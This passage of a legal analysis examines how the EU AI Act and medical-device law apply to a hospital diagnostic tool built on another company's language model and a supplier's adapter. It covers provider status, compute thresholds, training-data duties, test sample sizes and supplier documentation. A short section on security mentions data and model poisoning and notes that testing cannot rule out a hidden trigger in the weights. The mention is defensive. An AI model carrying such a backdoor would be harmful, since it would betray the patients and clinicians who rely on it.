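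The firm is now a provider under Article 25(1)(c), which applies when someone modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. Because the aid informs diagnosis, it is a high-risk medical device like C's tool, and the firm is also its manufacturer under the MDR. CERRE also concludes that a company becomes a provider when it uses an engineered prompt to turn a general chatbot into a recruitment tool, and stresses that the change of purpose triggers this, rather than any technical change.

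Since the IT firm sells the aid under its own name, it would probably count as a provider under the ordinary definition even without Article 25(1)(c). That provision still matters for the chatbot's maker, which must cooperate with the firm unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. It also matters for anyone who repurposes a system without rebranding it. A hospital that builds such an aid only for its own wards is in a more complicated position because device law has special rules for in-house products.

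The provider is harder to identify when nobody builds a product. Many employers now give all their staff a general assistant, and CERRE finds it unclear whether an employer becomes a provider when its HR staff use one to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems. The warning is reasonable, though it also suits companies that sell such assistants. A hospital has hardly given the assistant a new purpose if its doctors sometimes paste in a note and ask what they might have missed. It comes much closer to doing so if it issues a standard diagnostic prompt and tells the emergency department to run it on every patient.

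The rule is even harder to apply to AI agents. An assistant with access to a hospital's systems might start ranking patients when told vaguely to "sort out the backlog", even though nobody deployed it for triage. Article 25(1)(c) treats the person who changed the system's purpose as the provider, and here there may be no such person. CERRE considers the provision ill-suited to such systems and asks for guidance.

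Article 25 could also end up applying less fully to medical devices. Article 2(13), which the European Union added to the Act in July 2026, allows limits on the application of certain articles, including Article 25, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. The MDR has its own provisions on when a distributor or another party takes over a manufacturer's obligations, so Article 25 is a plausible candidate for such a limit.

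### Who is the provider of the model

Company A is the provider of the base model because it developed the model and was the first to supply it to another company on the EU market. The European Commission takes this view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Company C, which builds the model into a system, is then normally the provider of the system only.

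An exception applies to models first supplied outside the EU. If A were an American company and had clearly excluded the EU market, including use in systems meant for it, but C still built the model into a product for European hospitals, the European Commission would also treat C as the provider of the model. C would then have to provide documentation for a model it had not trained. European companies that build clinical tools from foreign models should check the licences for an EU exclusion.

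Recital 97 leaves B's role open. The Commission considers a downstream modifier the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. It measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs during training.

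If the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes such risk. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission uses as a rough indicator that a model is general-purpose.

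The criterion applies only to downstream companies. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, never creates a new model. If A had hired B to make the adapter, B's work would be part of the lifecycle of A's model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, it can be unclear who counts as the modifier. The European Commission then takes into account who controls the weights.

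The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It approved the text in July 2025 and formally issued it on 19 November 2025, the date on the Slovak version, *Usmernenia Komisie o rozsahu povinností poskytovateľov modelov AI na všeobecné účely* (European Commission, 2025). The publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025), showed no revision on 1 May 2026. The one-third criterion is in the guidelines and not in the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation.

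### The arithmetic for Company B

For large language models of the usual kind, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two are used when the model makes its prediction. About four more are used when the training program works backwards from the error, two to pass the error back through the layers and two to work out how the parameter should change.

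If A trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the estimated training compute is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. A third of A's estimated compute is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. B trained its adapter on 100 million tokens, which gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| | Tokens, for a model of this size | Compute in FLOP |
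|---|---|---|
| Training of A's base model | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fallback threshold, if B cannot know or estimate A's figure | about 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| B's adapter | 100 million | at most about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |

B is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000. The true gap is wider because the formula assumes that training updates every parameter. A's weights stay fixed while B trains, so B can skip most of the work of calculating how each weight should change, and its actual compute is closer to 4 × P × D. At the speed and utilisation that the Commission assumes for one common type of AI chip, 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would take a single chip about a day. Reaching the threshold would take about 1.2 million chip-hours.

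The number of parameters appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the test for anyone who retrains a whole model of this kind is whether they used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. At 1,000 tokens per clinical note, 5 trillion tokens would be 5 billion notes, far more than any ordinary medical fine-tune will use.

The fallback threshold is much stricter. A company that continued training A's model on 100 billion tokens of medical text would use 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. This is 2% of the normal threshold but above the fallback, so the company would become a model provider if it could neither find out nor estimate A's compute. A modifier's legal status can therefore depend on how open its supplier has been, which is odd. B does not become a model provider under either threshold, since the fallback is almost 800 times the compute used to train its adapter.

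So B is not the provider of a general-purpose model, or of an AI system as long as it ships only the adapter file and leaves the interface and the rest of the product to others. C uses the same file and has all the provider duties for a high-risk system from August 2028. If C had trained the adapter itself, it would have the same duties for the system and would still not be a model provider. B's remaining obligations come mainly from the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between C and its suppliers.

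### Whether compute is the right measure

One objection to the compute criterion is that it measures the amount of training rather than its effect. A day spent training an adapter can affect the model's answer to any question, including one about chest pain. Instructions, document searches and extra reasoning time can also change its answers without using any training compute. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 paper on governing AI at the time of use, finds that the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk does not account for this. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below such a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model.

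The Commission had an alternative. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed judging a modified model by how far its behaviour has moved from the original's. One method compares the two models' capability profiles, and another compares their answers question by question. The choice of method matters in medicine because two models might each get 90 out of 100 emergency cases right but fail on different cases. An adapter could leave the average unchanged while moving the errors from sprained ankles to torn aortas, and only the comparison of individual answers would reveal the change.

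Pacchiardi and colleagues treat compute, data and the fine-tuning method as faster and cheaper proxies for testing how a model's behaviour has changed. They suggest empirical studies of how well these proxies predict such changes, so their own paper offers no validated link between compute and behaviour. They know of no technique that can limit in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt that one will appear soon. This counts against reading the one-third criterion as a finding that smaller changes are harmless. Their own approach also has a gap, because it leaves policymakers to decide how much change makes a new model.

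*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* objects to both approaches, arguing that measures of intervention or behaviour cannot settle the matter until the model is defined. An adapter makes this a practical problem. The model could be A's weights alone, with B's file as an accessory, or the two together, and a test of changed behaviour makes sense only for the combination.

The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends it mainly as workable. Compute combines model size and the amount of data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily, which matters because many small companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them. The threshold is relative because the same fine-tune takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally. A modification above the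 threshold will probably also have used a lot of new data, which the duties on copyright and training summaries are meant to address. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the threshold today and says its approach may change.

Compute is a poor guide to clinical behaviour, as the critics argue, but using it as the threshold does limited harm to patients because model-provider duties do not include clinical testing. Even above the threshold, B would only have to document its own changes to the model, apply a copyright policy to the new data and publish a summary of that data. C would still have to check whether the combined model recognises a torn aorta, however little compute was used to train the adapter.

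Because B is not a model provider, it does not owe C the documentation that A owes. C has to get the details of B's training data and known weaknesses through its contract with B.

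## What the provider must prove when the base model is someone else's

Company C must show that its tool meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although it trained neither the model nor the adapter inside it. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the tool, and Article 17 requires the company to have a quality management system. Apart from one disputed paragraph on data, these requirements are just as strict for a provider that bought its model.

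*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the workload. Working with a bank's developers and compliance staff, the team turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation annex into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions for recruitment software built on another company's language model. The evidence a provider can offer depends on how open the model is. A provider with access to the weights can measure which parts of an input drove an output, while one using a closed model mostly has to change the input and watch the result. C can do both because it runs A's weights on its own machines. For example, it could delete the second blood pressure reading from a note and see whether the aortic tear drops off the list.

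### Risk management

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs for the tool's whole life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, C must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must remove risks through design where it can, control those that remain, and give hospitals the information and training they need.

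A missed tear is clearly foreseeable for a tool that suggests diagnoses from chest-pain notes, but C cannot easily repair A's weights. Article 9(3) limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. C would have a weak argument that this limit excludes a blind spot in A's model, because C could add a rule that lists a tear whenever a note records pain spreading to the back, or switch to another base model. If neither worked, C could still warn hospitals. The limit better fits risks such as a hospital having no CT scanner at night, which no change to the software would remove.

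C must also test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it set beforehand. For example, it might require the tool to list at least 90% of confirmed tears among its first five suggestions. C can run this test without knowing how A trained the model, so testing is its best protection against inherited weaknesses. But testing will only reveal the failures C looks for, and if A knows that its model misreads Polish abbreviations and C does not, C's test set may contain no Polish notes. Punzi and colleagues therefore treat the third-party model as a source of risk in itself, because of its limited transparency, its possible biases and updates that the provider does not control.

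### Training data that C has never seen

Article 10 is the hardest requirement to meet with a bought model. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must suit the tool's intended purpose and reflect the setting where hospitals will use it. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and gaps as possible. The provider must know where the data came from and how people labelled them, examine them for harmful biases, and identify gaps.

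The Act's definitions of training, validation and testing data, which MDCG 2025-6 sets out for device makers, differ from medical usage. Developers use training data to fit a system's learnable parameters and validation data to tune the training process. Testing data provide an independent check before release. Clinical validation, as doctors use the term, is therefore closer to what the Act calls testing.

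A trained its model on 15 trillion tokens that C has never seen. There are at least three readings of whether Article 10 covers them:

| Data | All-data reading | Development-data reading | Testing-only reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's pretraining corpus | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| B's clinical notes for the adapter | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| C's test cases | Covered | Covered | Covered |

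The 2026 amendment did not settle the matter. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (Davenport, 2025), a set of slides by the convenor of a working group on the standards, quotes the older wording of paragraph 1. The quoted part differs from the new text only in its cross-reference.

#### The case for covering everything

Almost every learnable parameter in C's tool got its value from A's corpus, so the corpus seems to meet the definition of training data. If the model gives less weight to chest pain in women, the cause may well be in that corpus. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) comes close to this reading. For a university admissions system, it concludes that Article 10 applies equally whether or not the system uses a general-purpose model. The provider would have to examine the training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination.

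The European Commission's summary of the article also refers to "all datasets used in high-risk AI systems". But the summary is not binding, and it extends the requirements to systems "not involving model training" without mentioning that, for those systems, paragraph 6 limits the requirements to testing data.

A strict version of the all-data reading would keep general-purpose language models out of high-risk devices altogether. According to MDCG 2025-6, training data must be representative of the intended patient population, and a general web corpus cannot meet that standard. Yet the European Union's 2026 amendment created a special code for notified bodies that assess systems built on general-purpose models, so the legislators evidently expect some of these systems to pass. Paragraph 3 reduces the problem by allowing several data sets to meet the criteria in combination, so B's clinical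 notes might make up for what A's corpus lacks.

A provider may also be unable to fix bad training data. Under Annex VII, if the data used to train a system don't meet the requirement, the provider must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment. B could retrain its adapter in about a day on one chip. Retraining A's model would take millions of chip-hours, and C has neither the data nor the money to do it.

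#### The case for covering only development data

The Act defines training data as data used to train an AI *system*, but A trained a model. Data governance must also suit the high-risk system's intended purpose, and A had no clinical purpose in mind when it collected its corpus. The Act covers that corpus separately, by requiring A to publish a summary of it.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) supports a narrow version of this view. It argues that a company building on someone else's model should largely rely on the supplier's documentation and pass it on, and that the Act does not require the company to document a web-scale corpus sample by sample. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that Article 10 presumes a finite data set that a provider can work on before deployment. It discusses AI agents that gather new data while in use, but the presumption is also hard to apply to a corpus that C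 cannot open.

The drawback of this reading is that nobody has to check A's corpus for clinical bias, since A's duties are general. C would have to detect the effects of any such bias in testing.

#### The case for covering only testing data

Paragraph 6 applies the data criteria only to testing data when a provider develops a system without "techniques involving the training of AI models". A company that writes instructions for a finished model trains nothing, so it might claim that this paragraph applies to it. Punzi and colleagues appear to take this view in their checklist. Their recruitment system uses a third-party model without further training, and their published questions on design choices and data sources concern only testing data. They handle biases inherited from the model under Article 9.

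But a language model is a product of training, no matter who trained it. Paragraph 6 reads more naturally as a rule for expert systems, which follow rules that people wrote and which the Act also covers. The testing-only reading would also reward outsourcing, because C would have to vouch for the clinical notes if it trained the adapter itself, but not if it bought the same adapter from B. That is hard to reconcile with a law that makes C responsible for a system that others built for it.

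The development-data reading fits the Act best. It covers the data chosen for the clinical purpose and requires evidence that C could realistically obtain. But no authority has confirmed it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the requirements for high-risk systems to later guidelines. According to MDCG 2025-6, those guidelines are expected to cover Article 10, with advice specific to medical devices to follow.

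Until then, C can prepare for more than one reading. It can file A's public summary, record what it doesn't know about the corpus as a data gap, and describe the tests it ran to compensate. It can also ask for an independent check, since MDCG 2025-6 notes that providers may use third parties that offer certified verification of data governance. An auditor could then examine A's or B's data without showing them to C.

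C needs more detail about B's notes, including which hospitals they came from, which patients they cover and who assigned the diagnoses. Recital 67, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also applies the quality criteria to labels. An emergency department that missed a tear may have recorded it as acid reflux, and if B used that diagnosis as the label, the adapter learned the department's mistake.

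### How many test cases are enough

Article 10 does not specify how many cases make a data set "sufficiently representative", and MDCG 2025-6 asks only for a sample "of adequate size". C therefore has to justify its own sample size.

Suppose C wants to know the tool's sensitivity, the share of patients with a tear for whom it lists one. If the measured sensitivity is p and the test set contains n patients with a tear, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

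1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% sensitivity and 50 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 8 percentage points. With 400 cases, it is about 3 points. The formula is unreliable for small samples, so the table also gives the Wilson interval, a standard correction.

| Tears in the test set | Tears listed | Simple margin | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | ±19 points | 60% to 98% |
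| 50 | 45 | ±8 points | 79% to 96% |
| 400 | 360 | ±3 points | 87% to 93% |

Only patients who have the condition count towards n. If one chest-pain patient in 1,000 has a tear, C would need the records of about 400,000 consecutive patients to find 400 tears. It will instead collect known cases from several hospitals and add patients without a tear for comparison. This works for measuring sensitivity but understates the share of listings that are false alarms. Suppose the tool also lists a tear for 5% of patients who don't have one. If half the patients in the test set have a tear, about 95% of those listings are correct, compared with fewer than 2% in the emergency department.

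Small groups are a bigger problem. Suppose the tool catches 90% of tears in 400 men but only 80% in 50 women. A ten-point gap could lead to deaths, but its margin of error is about 11 points, so C cannot rule out chance. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that the tool works equally well for both. C also could not collect enough cases to test every combination of patient characteristics. Two sexes, three age bands and four languages make 24 groups, and 400 tears in each would require 9,600 cases of a rare condition. C has to choose the groups where it has reason to expect trouble, such as patients whose symptoms are recorded through an interpreter, and be open about the uncertainty for the rest.

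The margin of error also covers only chance. If all 400 cases came from one university hospital, the interval of 87% to 93% applies only to that hospital. Hospital D may use other abbreviations, or have nurses write the triage notes, and the tool's sensitivity there could be 75%. C would learn more from forty cases at each of ten hospitals. Each hospital's figure would have a margin of about 9 points, but a hospital at 60% would still stand out. D could hardly run this check alone, because if it sees five tears a year, it will need ten years to collect 50.

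C's testing also depends on what data A and B used for training. The Act requires an independent evaluation, and a test isn't independent if the model was trained on the answers. A's corpus may contain published case reports or public collections of hospital records, and B may have trained its adapter on notes from the hospital that supplied C's test cases. C can't rule out overlap with A's corpus by inspecting it. The best protection is to test on unpublished notes written after A stopped collecting data, from hospitals whose notes B confirms it did not use.

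### Sensitive data for bias tests

To compare results between ethnic groups, C has to know patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity and health as special categories of personal data and restricts their use. Article 4a, which the European Union added in the 2026 amendment to replace Article 10(5), allows a provider of a high-risk system to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must meet six conditions:

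- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever is sooner.
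- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

The ban on access by others matters most in a supply chain. C can't send B the ethnicity data and ask it to fix the adapter, though C can report the results. If A's model ran only on A's servers, C could break the ban, on a literal reading, just by submitting notes that reveal ethnicity for a test. C avoids this by running the weights itself.

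The deletion rule is awkward too, because C will want to repeat the bias test after every update. C can keep the test reports, but it may have to collect new data each time.

Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, under the same conditions. Hospital D could therefore compare the tool's results between groups itself and give C only the totals, so that no patient's ethnicity leaves the hospital. B may also want to test its adapter for bias, but the permission may not cover it, because B is probably not a "provider" of either a system or a general-purpose model under the Act.

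The permission is available now, long before the high-risk duties begin. Recital 9 of the amendment explains that this timing is meant to let providers check for bias while they prepare. But Article 4a covers only bias work and gives B no general right to train on patient records.

### Documentation and logs

C's technical documentation must allow a notified body to judge whether the tool complies. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires C to explain how it used, integrated or modified pre-trained systems from third parties. C must also describe the system's general logic and key design choices, report accuracy for specific groups of patients, and include signed and dated test reports. Annex IV requires descriptions of the training data only "where relevant", so it does not settle the dispute over A's corpus.

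C can write some of this without help, because it knows how it cuts notes to length and what its standing instructions contain. It can't explain why B chose one set of hospitals over another or how A prepared its data. C depends on its suppliers for those parts, and their duty to provide the information is limited.

C can combine the documentation with its device file, and the amended Act lets small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form that notified bodies must accept. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, C must keep the file for ten years after release. A may withdraw the model and its web pages during that time, so C should store copies instead of links.

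Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically, so that C and D can identify risks and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems but not for clinical tools, so C has to decide what to record. For the patient with the missed tear, a useful log would contain the exact text that reached the model, the versions of A's weights and B's adapter, the standing instructions, D's settings and the full output. If C logged only the original note, nobody could later see that C's software had cut off the blood pressure reading. If the model runs on A's servers, C could be unable to record some of this, because A might change the model without changing its name.

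C must keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The logs contain health data, so C must also justify under data protection law what it records.

### Instructions, oversight and security

Article 13 requires instructions that tell hospitals what the tool is for, how accurate it is, and which circumstances could make it dangerous or less accurate. C cannot rely on A's published benchmark scores for this, because a medical licensing exam score, for example, measures A's model on exam questions, and C has to declare the accuracy of its whole tool on emergency notes. A useful entry would read something like: "Listed 45 of 50 confirmed aortic tears in adults; 95% interval 79% to 96%; not tested on notes in Polish." The Act does not explicitly require the interval, but without it a hospital could think the 90% detection rate is more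 certain than it is.

Under Article 14, C must design the tool so that people can oversee it. Doctors must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Interpretation is difficult with a language model because any reason it can give for a suggestion is also generated text and may not reflect what led to the suggestion. C would do better to highlight the passages whose removal changed the result in testing, and to warn the doctor when the tool has not read the whole note.

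Oversight is also much better at catching wrong suggestions than missing ones. A doctor can easily override a suggestion of acid reflux, but nothing on the screen prompts her to think of a tear that the tool left out. C could show a fixed list of dangerous causes of chest pain beside the model's suggestions, or ask the doctor for her own diagnoses first. The hospital is responsible for how it then organises oversight.

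Giving people more power to intervene in an AI system does not always make it safer. MDCG 2025-6 warns against letting people interrupt a highly autonomous surgical system during a critical step if the interruption would put the patient at risk.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the tool's life. Where appropriate, C must guard against attackers who manipulate training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning). B trained its adapter on top of A's weights, so an attacker could have tampered with either company's files. C can check that the files are the ones A and B released, limit who can replace them, and test with inputs designed to cause errors. But testing can't prove that the weights contain no hidden trigger, because C would have to guess the trigger to find it.

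Under the European Union's 2026 amendment, systems that meet the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. C can't use this provision because, as MDCG 2025-6 notes, the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

If C retrains the tool on new hospital notes, it must also watch for feedback loops, because the doctors who write those notes have seen the tool's suggestions. If the tool omits a tear and the doctor records reflux, the wrong diagnosis can become training data and make the next version worse.

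Article 17 requires C to have a quality management system that covers testing, data management, the handling of changes and incident reporting, among other things. It must also include "security-of-supply related measures", which for C should mean a plan for what happens if A withdraws its model or B goes out of business. The system can be proportionate to C's size, and C can build it into the quality system it already has as a device manufacturer. Device law has long required manufacturers to control their suppliers, so this is probably the most familiar part of the work. However, A has no certificate for how its model handles chest pain that is equivalent to the one a supplier of screws can send with each batch.

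### The conformity assessment

Under Article 43(3), the notified body that assesses C's tool as a device checks the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. It also assesses C's quality management system and, under Annex VII, can access training, validation and testing data where relevant. C should therefore make sure that B will give the notified body access to its clinical notes, even if B won't show them to C.

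The notified body's scrutiny depends partly on the device's class. For classes IIa and IIb, the MDR allows the body to examine the technical documentation for a representative sample of devices instead of every device, and MDCG 2025-6 confirms this sampling also applies to the AI requirements. If C's tool is in class III, as a plain reading of Rule 11 suggests, sampling does not apply.

For now, the European Union's 2026 amendment lets existing notified bodies under device law carry out the AI assessment if the authorities have already checked that they meet certain AI Act requirements, including those on competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It is unclear whether a body that has applied by then may continue while it waits for a decision. The article sets a date only for the application, but recital 18 describes the interim power as lasting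 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the device duties begin. C should ask its notified body when it expects to be designated under the AI Act.

It should also ask which technologies the notified body's designation covers. The amendment's new Annex XIV lists codes that define what a notified body may assess. To assess C's tool, a body needs AIP 0111, the code for the MDR's entry in the Act's list of product laws, and AIH 0301, the code for generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models. Systems that process images fall under a separate code, AIH 0204, so a notified body with long experience of AI for X-rays may lack the designation for C's tool. If C later turns the tool into an agent that orders scans by itself, it may need a body that also has AIH 0401, which covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI.

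Harmonised standards would make the assessment more predictable, but their delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Two of Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting them in a joint committee, JTC 21, including one on data and bias. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that would cover the AI Act and product laws such as the MDR together, but those will build on the AI standards, so they are unlikely to come first. Where C has no standard to apply, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail the solutions it used instead. For a rare condition, this would include its reasons for accepting 50 test cases instead of 400, and the notified body could reject those reasons.

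The requirements may still change for medical devices, because the Commission can limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 that device law already covers. It is most likely to limit the duties on risk and quality management, because the MDR has detailed rules on both. It is less likely to limit Article 10, because the MDR's data rules concern clinical evidence and do not deal specifically with the data used to train a model. The Commission's guidelines on fitting the remaining AI requirements into device procedures are due by 1 August 2027, which leaves C a year to use them.

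## What model and adapter suppliers must hand over

Company C can claim information from its suppliers under two articles of the AI Act. Article 53 requires Company A, as the provider of a general-purpose model, to document that model for companies that build on it. Article 25(4) requires C and each of its suppliers, including both A and Company B, to agree in writing on the information and help C needs.

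Article 53 already applies. Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, so for a medical device such as C's tool it applies from 2 August 2028. Until then, C has no right under the AI Act to anything from B. C's notified body will want the information well before that date, so C has to negotiate for it.

### Documentation for companies that build on a model

Under Article 53(1)(b), A must write documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to providers of AI systems who intend to integrate the model. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. C is entitled to this documentation, but B probably isn't, because a company that ships only an adapter does not provide an AI system. B has to rely on its licence or on whatever A publishes.

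Annex XII sets the minimum content. The general description, reproduced on Prighter's *Annex XII* page, includes the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can go into, the acceptable use policies, and the date and methods of release. The rest of *Annex XII* adds:

- the architecture, the number of parameters and the licence
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools, infrastructure and instructions needed for integration
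- the type and provenance of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider curated them

C can use the maximum input size to work out how long a triage note can be before its software has to cut it. The item on training data is less useful, because A could satisfy it with a line such as "public web pages, licensed books and code, filtered for quality". C could not tell from that whether the model was trained on much text about aortic tears in women.

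Annex XII doesn't mention test results. An assessor of a medical device would want to know how the model performs on clinical text and for which patients it does worse. The assessor would also ask about known failures, such as misreading "no chest pain" as chest pain, and whether C's test cases were in A's training data. The annex also doesn't require the supplier to disclose security weaknesses or give advance notice of changes.

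Annex XI requires A to record more than this for the authorities, including how it obtained and selected its data, its methods for detecting identifiable biases, and the computing power used in training. Annex XII leaves out all three. Without the compute figure, companies that modify a model may face the stricter fallback threshold.

The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, combines both lists in one form. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to keeping this documentation current and giving downstream providers the relevant information. Signatories also agree to provide further information that a downstream provider needs and requests, normally within 14 days.

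Authorities receive their part of the form only on request, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. One reason the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives for a request is to assess a high-risk system whose provider did not make the underlying model. The authority supervising C could therefore see how A looked for bias even if C cannot. C's notified body cannot request the information this way, because the Act's definition of a national competent authority does not include notified bodies.

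A's signature on the code does not prove that C has received enough. According to Recital 41 of the European Union's 2026 amendment, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

C can reasonably argue that A owes it more than the form. Annex XII lists what the documentation must contain "at least", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* page, and Article 53 separately requires documentation that enables C to comply. A could answer that its model has thousands of customers and that it cannot run clinical tests for each of them. That is a good reason for not having run such tests, but a poor one for leaving out weaknesses A already knows about. If A knows that its model confuses micrograms with milligrams and leaves this out, C hardly has a good understanding of the model's limitations.

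### The open-source exemptions

Three of the Act's exemptions for free and open-source releases affect what C can get from its suppliers, and they cover different things.

| Provision | What it exempts | What stays covered |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12) | AI systems, from the whole Act | High-risk systems, prohibited practices and systems with disclosure duties |
| Article 53(2) | General-purpose models, from the documentation duties to authorities and downstream providers | The copyright policy, the training-data summary and all models with systemic risk |
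| Article 25(4) | Publicly available tools, services, processes and components, from the written agreement | General-purpose models |

C gains nothing from publishing its tool as open source, because the tool is high-risk. A's model is below the threshold for presumed systemic risk, so Article 53(2) could free A from giving C the Annex XII documentation. To qualify, A must license the model so that anyone can access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it.

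The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models exclude licences that permit only research or non-commercial use. A licence that bans medical use is a harder case because A could defend the ban as a safety measure.

Under Recital 103, the exemptions also don't cover suppliers that charge for a component or make money from it in other ways, such as paid support. B sells its adapter to C, so B can't rely on the exemptions.

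An open model is easier for C to test, and C can keep the same version for as long as it likes. But C can't tell from the weights where the training data came from, and may have only A's public summary to put in its file.

### What changed in Article 25

The 2026 amendment changed some of the wording of Article 25 but not its structure. The comparison below uses the current EU AI Act and an annotated copy that keeps the earlier text of paragraph 2.

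| | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25(2): help for a company that takes over as provider | Necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance | The same, with three named items: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing |
| 25(2): effect of ruling out high-risk use | No duty "to hand over the documentation" | No duty "to cooperate with the new providers and hand over the documentation" |
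| 25(4): what the supplier provides | An AI system, tools, services, components or processes | The same, plus an AI model |
| 25(4): open-source exemption | Does not cover general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 25(5): protection of trade secrets | Refers to paragraphs 2 and 3 | Unchanged |

These changes have almost no drafting history. The law firm A&O Shearman reported in June 2026 that they first appeared in the trilogue, the closing negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and that no institution had them in its mandate. None of the amendment's 47 recitals explains them. The original Act already required a written agreement, though the firm's summary could leave the impression that this requirement was new.

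Adding "AI model" to paragraph 4 probably changed little for A. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026, for CERRE) already counted models as components under the older text. The new wording mainly stops A from arguing that a model isn't a component.

### What C can ask for

Article 25(4) requires the two companies to specify the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that will let C comply fully with the Act. They must base this on the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the Act doesn't define for a language model or a set of clinical notes.

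Schnurr proposes a workable limit. Each request must be necessary for one of C's particular duties, and the supplier must provide at least what C needs and cannot reasonably find out for itself. The more an input affects the system's risks, the more C may ask about it. Under this approach, C couldn't demand that A measure how often the tool misses an aortic tear, since C can measure that itself. C could ask whether A removed medical pages from its corpus, because no test of the tool would reliably reveal this.

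The table below applies Schnurr's categories of information to the example.

| C's duty | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks A has identified, and what it did and didn't test | Cases where the adapter makes A's model worse |
| Data (Article 10) | Sources, filtering and the date A stopped collecting | Hospitals, patient groups, labelling and known gaps |
| Logs (Article 12) | Access to logs, if the model runs on A's servers | A version number for every release |
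| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | Test methods and results, known triggers for errors, vulnerabilities | The same, and the exact version of A's model it used |
| Monitoring after release (Article 72) | Notice of changes and newly found faults | The same |

C will not know to ask about a fault that A discovers next year. Schnurr therefore recommends that suppliers provide some information on request and be required to send other information unprompted. The second kind takes more work for A, which would have to keep a list of the customers that use its model in high-risk systems, but it is the kind that could have alerted C to the micrograms.

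### Helping a company that takes over

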